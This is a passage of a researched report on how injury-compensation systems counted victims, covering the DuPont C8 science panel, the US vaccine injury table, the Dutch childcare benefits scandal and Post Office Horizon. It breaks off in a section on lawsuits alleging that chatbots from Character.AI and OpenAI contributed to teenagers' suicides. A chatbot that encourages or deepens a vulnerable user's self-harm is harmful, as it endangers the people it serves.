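In West Virginia, the same legal system produced one of the largest American studies of a chemical's health effects. DuPont had used C8, also called PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg since the 1950s, and had released it into the air, landfills and the Ohio River. Judge Jane Stranch (2022), in *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co*, recounts that DuPont knew by the 1960s that C8 was toxic to animals, and by the late 1980s considered it a possible human carcinogen. The public learned of the contamination through disclosures in a lawsuit filed in 1998. Local people then sued, and in 2002 a court allowed nearly 80,000 who had drunk the contaminated water to sue as a group.

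The plaintiffs had good evidence of exposure to C8 but little evidence of harm. Earlier research, mostly on male factory workers, had given inconsistent results. In November 2004 the two sides agreed to a $107 million settlement. DuPont would clean the water and pay for three jointly chosen epidemiologists to study whether C8 was harmful. Nobody in the group could sue over an illness until the epidemiologists finished.

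The group also voted to make their cash awards depend on a medical examination. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) reports that each person who could prove a year's exposure received $150 for completing a health survey and $250 for giving blood, whatever the results showed. In 13 months, 69,030 people took part, roughly 80% of the residents. Their typical C8 level was about 33 nanograms per millilitre of blood, compared with about 5 in the general population. When a second laboratory's checks disagreed with the first by about 30%, the project retested some 25,000 samples.

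The three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, used these data and conducted new studies. They estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions and where the person had lived, then compared disease rates in people with high and low exposure. Nearly all participants stood to gain from a finding against DuPont, so the hope of payment alone was unlikely to make the highly exposed look sicker than the rest. Participants also did not know their C8 levels when they enrolled, according to *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children*. They could still guess their levels from where they lived, and those who suspected a high level might have reported more illness. The project guarded against this by checking 18 kinds of reported diagnosis against medical records.

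### What "probable link" meant

The panel had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to C8, which the settlement defined as a link that was more likely than not to exist in this group. The scientists were unsure how to apply this definition, and in January 2010 Fletcher asked both sides for guidance. Robert Bilott (2010), the group's lawyer, whose clients would benefit from a lower standard, replied that it differed in important ways from the "causation" standards the scientists were used to. The scientists later described a probable link as meaning that C8 had more likely than not contributed to disease, which is close to causation.

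In 2012 the C8 Science Panel reported probable links for six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia. It found no probable link for about 50 other diseases.

These findings bound both sides. DuPont could no longer dispute general causation for the six conditions, though it could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness. Group members with any of the other diseases permanently lost the right to sue DuPont over them, even if later research found a link. The settlement therefore helped uncover some injuries but prevented the courts from ever recognising others.

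A probable link between C8 and a disease did not mean that C8 had probably caused any particular patient's case. If C8 raised the rate of a cancer only slightly, a patient with no other evidence should still lose on specific causation.

About 3,500 people sued after the panel reported. DuPont lost the first three trials and in 2017 settled the remaining cases for $670.7 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*. Travis Abbott, who had drunk the water from the age of six and had lost both testicles to cancer, sued later that year. The judge did not let DuPont argue that his exposure had been too low to cause cancer, because the settlement had fixed the threshold. The jury awarded him $40 million but could not agree on the case of a woman with kidney cancer, which was heard at the same trial.

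The American Tort Reform Association's *In Re Dupont de Nemours and Company C-8 Litigation* summarises a 2016 objection that the courts were blending general and specific causation. The objection has some merit, because the panel had found that risk rose with exposure, so the likelihood that C8 made a person ill should depend on their dose. But DuPont had agreed to the threshold in the settlement.

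### Later research on the six conditions

*Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviewed what other researchers had found since. The evidence on kidney cancer had become somewhat stronger. A US National Cancer Institute study compared 324 patients with 324 similar people and found that risk rose with C8 levels, although an earlier study of factory workers had found no such increase. The evidence on testicular cancer was still suggestive, but almost all of it came from the panel's own studies.

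The link between C8 and high cholesterol had the most consistent support. Most studies measured both at the same time, so the link might arise because some people's bodies retain more of both. But one of the panel's studies had followed 560 adults over time and found that cholesterol fell most in those whose C8 fell most. C8 did not seem to increase heart disease, the main reason to worry about high cholesterol. The reviewers also saw evidence of a link between C8 and ulcerative colitis.

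Although they were reviewing their own work, the former panel members thought the evidence on thyroid disease had become weaker. A Swedish study of people who had drunk contaminated water found no rise in thyroid disease with exposure. It was not a close test of the original finding, however, because those people had been exposed mainly to related chemicals and had lower C8 levels than people in the Ohio Valley.

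In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans. It relied mainly on animal experiments and on biological changes in exposed people, but rated the direct evidence on kidney and testicular cancer in humans as limited. U.S. Right to Know's *PFAS health concerns and efforts to regulate forever chemicals* reports that US regulators warned in 2021 that C8 might do harm at much lower levels than they had thought. If so, the panel may have underestimated the risks, because its comparison group had also drunk contaminated water.

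### Why the results differed

| | Silica screening | C8 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Claimants' law firms, through screening companies | DuPont, under a settlement |
| Who chose the experts | One side | Both sides |
| Did payment depend on the answer? | Yes, for N&M's main clients | No |
| Comparison group | None | People with lower exposure |
| Was the result binding? | No | Yes, on both sides |

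The source of the money seems to have mattered least. DuPont funded the C8 study and then paid hundreds of millions of dollars because of its findings. The company could not replace the scientists if it disliked their results, and participants received the same amount whether they were ill or well. In the silica screening, the doctors' incentives were less direct than N&M's. Harron usually received $125 per person, apparently regardless of what he found, but N&M had little reason to keep hiring a doctor who mostly found healthy lungs.

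A comparison group could have exposed the silica diagnoses as unreliable much earlier. Someone could have mixed in X-rays of office workers who had never handled silica, without telling the X-ray readers which were which. A reader who diagnosed silicosis in most of the office workers would have lost all credibility.

The two cases also differed in what had to be established, so comparing them is not a clean test of incentives. Everyone agreed that silica caused silicosis, and the dispute was over who had it. A specialist can usually determine that in 60 to 90 minutes, so six specialists could have examined all 10,000 claimants in about a year. In the C8 case many people were undoubtedly ill, but examining any one patient could not show whether C8 caused kidney cancer. Answering that question took seven years and data from tens of thousands of people, including blood tests to help establish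 their exposure. A neutral panel on AI harms might use chat logs for the same purpose.

A neutral study is also easier to agree on before either side knows what it will find. In 2004 both DuPont and the people who had drunk the water could hope the findings would support them. By the time Jack proposed neutral doctors for the silica claimants, their lawyers already had thousands of positive diagnoses, and new examinations could only reduce that number.

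## The American vaccine injury table

The US government publishes a list of injuries that it presumes certain vaccines cause. Since 1988, many Americans who believe a vaccine injured them have therefore not had to prove what made them ill, as the silica and C8 claimants had to do in court.

The table dates from the 1980s, when lawsuits made it hard for vaccine manufacturers to find affordable insurance and Congress feared that they would stop producing. In 1986 Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a no-fault scheme that claimants generally have to use before they can sue a manufacturer. Vaccine buyers fund it through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

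The claimant files a petition in a federal court in Washington against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The department's doctors review the medical records, and a special master, who acts as the judge, decides the case. Most injuries must have lasted more than six months to qualify. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, even in a lost case if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). In return, the lawyer cannot take a share of the award.

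The Vaccine Injury Table sets out which injuries are presumed to be caused by a vaccine and how soon they must begin. In the rows for tetanus vaccines, reproduced in the CDC's *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act*, a severe allergic reaction must start within four hours and a shoulder injury within 48. If a man's shoulder starts to hurt 40 hours after a tetanus shot and his injury fits the table's definition, he wins unless the government proves another cause. If the pain starts at 60 hours, he has to prove that the vaccine caused it, with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

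By August 2026 the programme had received 30,096 petitions, paid 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs the programme. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so a paid claim is weak evidence of a vaccine injury. Paid claims are also rare, at about two per million doses distributed for claims filed between 2006 and 2024.

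### Shoulder injuries

Most people's arms ache after an injection, but a few people have pain for months and cannot lift the arm properly. The programme's doctors described 13 such patients from its claim files and named the condition in *Shoulder injury related to vaccine administration (SIRVA)* (Atanasoff, Ryan and colleagues, 2010). They suggested that the vaccinator had missed the muscle and injected the tissues beneath it.

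Shoulder claims then grew from 2.5% of petitions in 2011 to 41.9% in 2016, according to Hesse, Atanasoff and colleagues in *Shoulder Injury Related to Vaccine Administration (SIRVA)*. They made up 54% over the two fiscal years to 2019, according to Avalere Health's *Opportunities to Modernize the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. The table below lists HRSA's totals for all petitions alongside the main events. Fiscal years start in October, but the 2011 and 2016 shares are for calendar years.

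| Fiscal year | All petitions | Shoulder claims and the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 386 | 2.5% of petitions |
| 2013 | 504 | |
| 2015 | 803 | Government proposes listing the injury |
| 2016 | 1,120 | 41.9% of petitions |
| 2017 | 1,243 | Listing takes effect in March |
| 2019 | 1,282 | 54% of petitions over two years |
| 2020 | 1,192 | Government proposes removing the injury |
| 2021 | 2,057 | Removal rule published in January, cancelled in April |
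| 2022 | 1,029 | |
| 2025 | 1,300 | |

Most of the rise came before the listing, so the presumption cannot have started it. Until 2017 these claimants had to prove causation, but the government often made that easy. Its doctors reviewed 808 claims for this kind of injury from mid-2010 to 2016 and recommended conceding 476 of them. Lawyers would have noticed this pattern. Milmoe (2020), a former attorney for the programme, recounted that a firm founded by a colleague began to take vaccine cases after the colleague had a severe shoulder injury herself.

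The National Academies' *Shoulder Injuries and Vaccines* (2024) concluded that a misplaced injection can inflame the bursa, a fluid-filled sac that cushions the joint, and can damage tendons, nerves and bone. It found evidence against vaccines causing chronic disease of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, and inadequate evidence on whether they cause frozen shoulder. The committee avoided the term SIRVA (shoulder injury related to vaccine administration), which some doctors regard as a medico-legal term rather than a diagnosis. A SIRVA claim may therefore involve either a genuine vaccine injury or ordinary tendon wear.

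If detection explains the rise, there should be enough injured people to account for the claims. In *Risk of Shoulder Injury Related to Vaccine Administration for COVID-19 and Influenza*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a Californian health system for shoulder problems that began within a week of vaccination and lasted more than 30 days. The doctor's notes had to name the vaccine as a possible cause and give no other. They found 115 cases per million flu shots and 184 per million Covid shots. An earlier study cited by the National Academies counted only bursitis and estimated 7.78 extra cases per million people given a flu vaccine.

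Americans receive roughly 150 million flu shots a year:

150,000,000 × 1.15 ÷ 10,000 = 17,250 shoulder injuries

150,000,000 × 7.78 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,167 extra cases of bursitis

By 2019, the programme was receiving about 680 shoulder claims a year across all vaccines. If the higher estimate is right, most injured people never claim. The lower estimate also exceeds the number of claims, but most people with bursitis recover completely, many of them too soon to qualify for compensation. If bursitis were the only shoulder injury that vaccines caused, many claimants would probably have a condition that a vaccine did not cause.

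The higher estimate could include coincidences, because Zheng and colleagues had no unvaccinated group. The timing suggests there were few. Of their 265 confirmed cases, 251 began in the first two days and only 14 in the next five. Pain unrelated to the injection should have started at an even rate all week, and at the rate seen in the last five days, only about six cases would have begun in the first two. But this argument depends on patients' memories. They typically first saw a doctor about seven weeks after the shot, and someone who blames an injection may remember the pain as starting sooner than it did. Doctors may also have been more willing to blame the vaccine when the pain began quickly.

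There is also good reason to suspect that some ordinary shoulder injuries were relabelled as vaccine injuries. Shoulder injuries account for about 1% of visits to American primary care doctors, whereas most other injuries on the table are rare. Hesse and colleagues, several of whom worked for the programme, thought it possible, "if not probable", that it had paid for shoulder injuries unrelated to vaccination. Scans of claimants whose cases the programme conceded often showed torn or inflamed tendons, but these are common in middle age, and the claimants' median age was 51.

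Applying the shares to HRSA's totals gives about 10 shoulder petitions in 2011 and about 470 in 2016. Petitions for everything else also rose over that period, from about 375 to 650, so the shoulder petitions were not relabelled from other headings in the programme. If people did relabel their pain, they would otherwise have put it down to something like age or gardening and never filed a claim.

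Detection probably started the rise, because the programme's doctors had identified a real injury that few patients or doctors knew about. Most doctors still do not use the injury's name, which appeared in the records of only 7 of the 265 Californian cases. Relabelling then added an unknown number of claims. Researchers could estimate that number by counting cases of lasting shoulder pain that begin within two days of a vaccination in the opposite arm, since the injection cannot have caused them.

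### The attempt to remove shoulder injuries

In July 2020 the US health department (HHS) proposed removing shoulder injury from the table. HHS did not deny that people were hurt, but argued in *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2020) that the cause was a badly placed needle rather than the vaccine, and that Congress had not meant the fund to pay for a vaccinator's negligence. The change would have given injured people reason to sue the pharmacist or nurse instead.

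The programme's advisory commission, which includes doctors, lawyers and members of the public, voted unanimously against the change. All 26 speakers at the public hearing also opposed it. The department published the removal rule anyway on 21 January 2021, the day after President Trump left office. The Biden administration cancelled it in April, a day before it was due to take effect. HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2021) contrasts the hasty removal with the years of review before the listing, and adds that removing the injury from the table might discourage people from giving Covid vaccines for fear of lawsuits.

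The removal would have applied only to petitions filed after it took effect, so claimants had a strong reason to file before then. This is the most likely explanation for the jump to 2,057 petitions in fiscal 2021. Petitions dipped only slightly in 2022 and were back to their usual level by 2023, whereas they should have fallen well below normal if people had merely filed early. Many of the extra claimants might therefore never have filed without the deadline. They could have been injured people whom the publicity reached, or people with weak claims whom lawyers had previously turned away.

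### The autism cases

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described twelve children in *The Lancet* and suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Readers did not learn until years later that a lawyer preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Other campaigners blamed thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative that manufacturers had used in several childhood vaccines.

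American parents turned to the compensation programme, and petitions rose from 215 in fiscal 2001 to 2,592 in fiscal 2003. The injury table did not list autism, so the families had to prove causation. The court grouped their petitions, which eventually numbered more than 5,000, and the families' lawyers put forward six test cases. In the first three, they argued that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and thimerosal had together caused a child's autism. In the other three, they blamed thimerosal alone. Special masters rejected the first three cases in February 2009 and the others in March 2010.

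Much of the families' physical evidence came from a Dublin laboratory that reported finding measles virus in the bowels of autistic children. The government's experts attributed these results to contamination, and the special masters found the laboratory unreliable. Large studies also contradicted the families' theory. Danish researchers had followed more than 537,000 children and reported in 2002 that autism was no more common among vaccinated children. The families' lawyers replied that a study of a whole population could miss harm to a small group of vulnerable children. Any such study has this limitation, which justifies further research but doesn't show that the group exists. The families had to show that the vaccine had more likely than not caused the harm.

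Money and numbers were not enough to win these families recognition. They had a well-stocked fund to claim from, thousands of fellow claimants, and lawyers who could expect payment even if they lost. According to HRSA, lawyers in dismissed cases received about 2,600 payments, totalling $28 million, between fiscal 2011 and 2014, and the autism petitions probably account for most of them. The Danish study was useful because its data were independent of the claims. National registers recorded which children had been vaccinated and which had autism, whatever their parents believed about the cause. Nobody had comparable data on shoulder injuries in 2010, when the evidence came largely from patients seeking compensation.

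Some autistic children did receive compensation for injuries described as something other than autism. Hannah Poling had a disorder of the cells' energy supply. The government conceded her petition, accepting that vaccines had aggravated the disorder and that a brain disease with features of autism had followed. The concession gave other families a reason to describe a child's condition as brain disease, though it was not a finding that vaccines cause autism.

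Even the official count of these cases is unreliable. HRSA's 2026 statistics list 5,448 petitions under chickenpox vaccine since 1988, only 12 of them successful. Another part of the same document shows 64 successful chickenpox petitions among those filed since 2006 alone. The 5,448 are probably mostly autism petitions listed under the wrong heading.

### Who decides what is listed

The health secretary, a politician, makes the final decision on the table. Before changing it, the secretary must give the advisory commission 90 days to comment, then hold a public hearing and allow at least 180 days for public comment. Under its guiding principles, the commission aims for a scientifically credible table and treats the National Academies' conclusions as credible, but the secretary can overrule its advice. Opponents can challenge the decision in court. Within about four years, shoulder injury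 was added to the table, nearly removed and then kept, while the medical evidence changed little. Whoever kept a similar table for AI injuries would have the same power to decide which injuries to list.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines for years before he became health secretary in 2025, now has the power to change the table. A biotechnology industry group urged the commission to keep its guiding principles, in comments that HRSA (2025) published for the commission's December meeting. The following March Aaron Siri, a lawyer for people claiming vaccine injuries and an ally of Kennedy, petitioned for a longer list and threatened to sue if Kennedy did not update it, according to Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026). In May the Congressional Research Service noted press speculation that Kennedy might try to add autism.

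Listing autism would shift to the government the burden of proof that the families failed to meet in 2009 and 2010. The government would have to prove another cause for each child who met the table's definition and time limit, which it could seldom do, because doctors rarely know why a particular child is autistic. The fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, and awards have averaged about $378,000, so about 12,400 average awards would empty it. Courts would be recognising autism as a vaccine injury against the best medical evidence, and campaigners could cite each payment as proof that vaccines cause it.

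Kennedy cannot make every change alone. The programme does not cover Covid vaccines, and adding them would take an act of Congress as well as new regulations. Almost 11,000 people had filed Covid vaccine claims with a separate federal scheme by March 2026.

He has more freedom over how the government collects reports of harm. In October 2026 his department announced a new clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Busy doctors probably leave real reactions unreported, so the payments may improve detection. They will also bring in more reports of illnesses that followed vaccination by coincidence, since a doctor needs only a suspicion to file a report.

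## Two government software scandals: Dutch childcare benefits and Post Office Horizon

The vaccine table spares some claimants from having to prove what injured them, whereas Dutch parents and British subpostmasters faced a presumption against them. For years, officials and judges assumed that the official records were right and that anyone who disputed them was dishonest or careless. Both governments eventually began to pay compensation, and the number of recognised victims rose from almost none to about 44,000 in the Netherlands and more than 12,000 in Britain.

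### The childcare benefit checks

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother received €9,000 towards a childminder and had to pay €1,000 herself. If she could produce receipts for only €800 of her own share, she had to repay the whole €9,000. The law had no hardship clause that let officials reduce the bill.

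In 2013 a benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang caused a political scandal, and the authority began to look harder for cheats. Special teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped their clients' benefits as a group. The authority also used a self-learning risk model, trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model calculated which characteristics went with the incorrect applications and scored new ones, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it was discriminatory.

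The model could not stop anyone's benefit by itself, but officials who received a high-scoring file had no way to see what had raised the score. Many families also got into trouble through ordinary paperwork. If a nursery's annual statement was missing or did not match the application, the authority wrote to ask for proof, and a parent who did not answer could lose the whole year's benefit. Palmen (2026), the junior finance minister in charge of redress, told parliament that the authority had sent an average of about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018.

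Some families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused to let parents pay in instalments if it suspected intent or gross negligence. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) lists serious financial trouble, divorces and children taken from their parents' custody among the consequences.

These parents knew that they had been hurt and whom to blame, but nobody in authority believed them. Officials often did not tell them which document was missing. Judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until the highest administrative court abandoned it in October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had used one agency. According to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry report, this was then seen as an isolated case whose problems were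 already solved.

### The flat payment

The week after the inquiry reported, the cabinet promised every victim at least €30,000. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, reported that the authority then put the number of victims at about 9,000, and that the junior minister expected €30,000 to be enough for about half of them. Earlier in 2020 the government had planned for just over 20,000 parents who might qualify for some kind of redress. The number of applicants reached 31,325 by April 2021 and eventually rose to 69,577.

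The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025 (22e VGR)* (2026), explains how the ministry calculates each award. The ministry repays the amount the parent lost, then adds 25% of that amount as damages for financial harm and €500 for each half-year that the trouble lasted. A parent who lost €4,000 and whose case stayed open for ten years would be due €4,000 plus €1,000 and €10,000, or €15,000 in total, which the ministry would raise to the €30,000 minimum. About 61% of recognised parents received no more than €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.

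| Position on 31 December 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 69,577 |
| Recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| of whom only at the full review | about 14,740 |
| Rejected at the full review | about 19,800 |
| Withdrew after failing the first check | 5,286 |
| Withdrew for other reasons | 439 |
| Still waiting for a result | about 360 |

The 19,800 is the number of applicants minus the other groups, because the ministry gives no total for rejections. About 25,000 people were turned down, including those who gave up after failing the first check. That number may still fall, because the ministry had received about 2,500 objections over whether someone was a victim.

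### Hidden victims or unharmed applicants

A third of the recognised parents failed a quick first check and qualified only at the full review, when staff had more time and parents could tell their stories. One would expect this if the payment was uncovering real injuries that the records did not show clearly. The early estimates were also probably low, since they came from an authority that had spent years denying there was a problem.

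The offer of €30,000 also attracted people who could not have qualified. By the end of 2025, 277 people who had no children or had never received childcare benefit had objected to the rejection of their claims. Some of them may have confused childcare benefit with another benefit that the authority had reclaimed from them.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported a much larger error. According to NL Times, NRC cited internal emails, memos and seven people close to the process, and concluded that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. The dispute is mostly about old letters. The redress office treated stopping a benefit without first giving the parent a chance to respond as a sign of bias. If a parent said that no letter had come and the office had no copy, the office believed her. Some officials warned early on that this was too generous.

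In the summer of 2024 the office learned that a database of letters and replies might exist after all, and government auditors later found its entries consistent. Palmen responded that the database shows only that a standard letter went out. Some parents had taken their papers to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly. She also said that a missing letter was never a ground for compensation by itself, though it could contribute to a finding of bias. But she conceded that 87% of parents had answered the letters or reminders, and that it was implausible the authority had lost replies on a large scale.

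Nobody can check NRC's number against official statistics, because the redress office did not systematically record why it had found bias in each case. The office recognised about 34,000 parents as victims of institutional bias in at least one year. If NRC is right, that finding was wrong for at least 59% of them. This share seems high, but it is possible because the rule accepted a parent's memory of her mail from ten years earlier.

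NRC's 20,000 is an estimate of how many people did not meet the criteria, and the number who feigned a loss or suffered none could be much smaller. A parent whom the office paid for the wrong reason may still have been harmed. The authority could have sent her every letter and still have reclaimed €9,000 over one missing receipt, and the harshness of the system was a separate ground for compensation. A mother who had forgotten a letter from 2011 was also not lying.

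Palmen argued that only a new review of every case would settle the matter, and she refused to order one because it would be impractical and would upset parents. But reviewing a random sample of 400 of the 34,000 cases would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken findings to within about five percentage points. Parents would not risk losing money, because the government has already promised not to take any back. The reviewers would still have to decide whether to trust the parents or the database when the two disagreed.

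According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC found that recognising so many people under the generous rule had also delayed help for those the government had treated unjustly.

### Proof of further losses

Some parents had lost a house, a business or years of earnings, worth far more than €30,000. They could claim these further losses from a separate commission, which assessed each case. Parents had to show that the benefit dispute had plausibly caused the loss, and how large it was. A divorce in 2014, for instance, might have resulted from the debts or might have happened anyway.

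This commission became very slow. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, estimated that it would have needed at least another ten to twenty years. More than 20,000 parents had claimed further losses by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to do so eventually. The ministry therefore steered the waiting parents towards two routes that rely on standard amounts, the foundation SGH, which assesses the loss from the parent's story, and MijnHerstel, the ministry's online desk. Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they must again show that the claimed cause of their losses is plausible.

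The new routes have been slow too. SGH had about 7,250 open claims in July 2026. In September it was completing about 300 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At that rate, these claims alone would take two years. Palmen wanted at least 675 a month, which would cut that to eleven months. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, a third of the time SGH needs, but four in five parents choose SGH. Perhaps they want someone to listen to them, or do not trust a ministry website after what happened. By October the government was expected to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

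The demand for proof cannot explain all of this delay. The first round had a much lower threshold and still took about five years, because so many people applied. The government also kept redesigning the schemes for further losses, and some parents waited, hoping for a better one.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was accounting software that did not learn from data or make predictions. The British Post Office introduced it in its branches from 1999 to record transactions and calculate how much cash each branch should have. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them answerable for shortfalls. If Horizon showed £25,000 and the safe held £20,000, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the £5,000 difference. Some paid out of their savings. To open the next morning, others signed accounts stating that the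 cash was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

English law had recently made such charges easier to prove. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its records. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament dropped this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the change to a 1999 Act. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

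A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault. But the Post Office and its supplier Fujitsu held the records of known faults, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. It told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so no court examined the software in their cases.

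The presumption can mislead badly when thefts are rare, even though computers usually work. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, which makes 520,000 balances a year. If the software wrongly shows a shortfall once in every thousand balances, it produces 520 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters also steal 100 times a year, about 84% of shortfalls are false. An expert could truthfully testify that the software was right 99.9% of the time even though most of the people on trial were innocent.

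The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. The annual rate had risen more than sixfold. Anyone who trusted Horizon could attribute the increase to better detection of theft, but the software could also have been creating the shortfalls. The number of convictions could not show which explanation was correct.

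### How the British count grew

The turning point was a civil case in which 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. They could afford expert witnesses, and through disclosure they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which defendants in the criminal trials had not had. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs and defects in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had already agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case, but most of the money went on legal costs.

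Appeal courts then began to overturn convictions individually, but this was slow. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 2 June 2025* (UK government, 2025) lists only 111 eligible claimants in the compensation scheme for people cleared this way. On 24 May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of other convictions at once, with no check on whether each person was innocent. Ministers accepted that it might clear some people who had stolen, and they required anyone who wanted compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime.

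Most subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls had never been prosecuted. They could apply to the Horizon Shortfall Scheme. It had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 19 December 2025*. After the scheme closed to new claims, the government reopened it in October 2022. In early 2024 a television drama made the scandal famous, and soon afterwards the government offered a fixed £75,000 to claimants who did not want to prove their exact losses.

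The scheme had received 14,609 claims by July 2026 and settled 12,260, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). More than 9,300 claimants had taken the fixed sum. The number of claims had grown sixfold since 2021, although most of the shortfalls were many years old. The drama and the fixed sum came within about three months of each other, so it is hard to say which persuaded more people to apply. Some of the shortfalls were probably due to miscounted tills or theft by staff, but after twenty years few branches could prove the cause.

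The search has since extended to older software. In October 2025 the government opened a scheme for subpostmasters who had suffered shortfalls with Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. The UK government's *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows payments of over £8.5 million. Some of the 90 earlier convictions may therefore have been wrong, and in that case the increase in convictions under Horizon would understate the increase in wrongful convictions.

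### Changing the presumption

In January 2025 the UK government published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) to seek views on the rule. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the government's proposals would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. A balance that Horizon calculated would presumably count as generated, and a photograph on a phone as recorded. Many cases would be harder to classify, since modern phones also use software to alter the pictures they take.

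In its response, BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, Computer Weekly reported. The judge in the Horizon trial warned that there was no simple replacement. Bringing back section 69 would make prosecutors prove the reliability of every routine computer record, even those nobody had reason to doubt. A narrower change could require a party relying on disputed software to hand over its error logs, which would have helped the subpostmasters more than a certificate from Fujitsu that Horizon was working.

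In September 2026, twenty months after asking for views, the government still listed its call for evidence as closed, with no outcome.

### Comparing the two counts

When evidence was missing, the Dutch redress office ruled for the claimant, while the English criminal courts assumed the computer was right. The resulting errors may be similar in size. If NRC is right, the Dutch approach added at least 20,000 people to the count of victims. In Britain more than 12,000 people have now settled shortfall claims that the Post Office had refused to recognise for up to twenty years.

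Most of those 12,000 never stood trial, so the presumption was not the only reason for the British undercount. It probably affected them indirectly, because each conviction gave the Post Office another reason to insist that Horizon was sound, and a subpostmaster who had seen a colleague go to prison had good reason to pay quietly.

Britain could also identify some victims who had not come forward, because courts keep records of convictions. This allowed Parliament to clear people who had never appealed. The Dutch authority had records of whose benefits it had stopped, but the government waited for parents to apply and did not record why it accepted them. Palmen told parliament that nobody had foreseen a need for that information when the work began.

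## Lawsuits over psychological harm from chatbots

Chatbot users and their families often already have the records, whereas the subpostmasters had to go to court to see Fujitsu's error logs. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in California in April 2025, his parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. The family and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both rely on those conversations but draw opposite conclusions about why he died.

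### From Character.AI to proceeding 5431

The first American lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot concerned Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a *Game of Thrones* character on the service, and his mother sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let most of the case proceed. The mother and several other families settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The company had barred minors from open-ended chats before the settlement.

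Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. On 6 November the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against the company, and a week later they asked for all eight to go before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February and is the source of the case numbers below.

| Case | Number | User and alleged outcome |
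|---|---|---|
| Raine | CGC-25-628528 | Adam Raine, 16, died |
| Lacey | CGC-25-630808 | Amaurie Lacey, 17, died |
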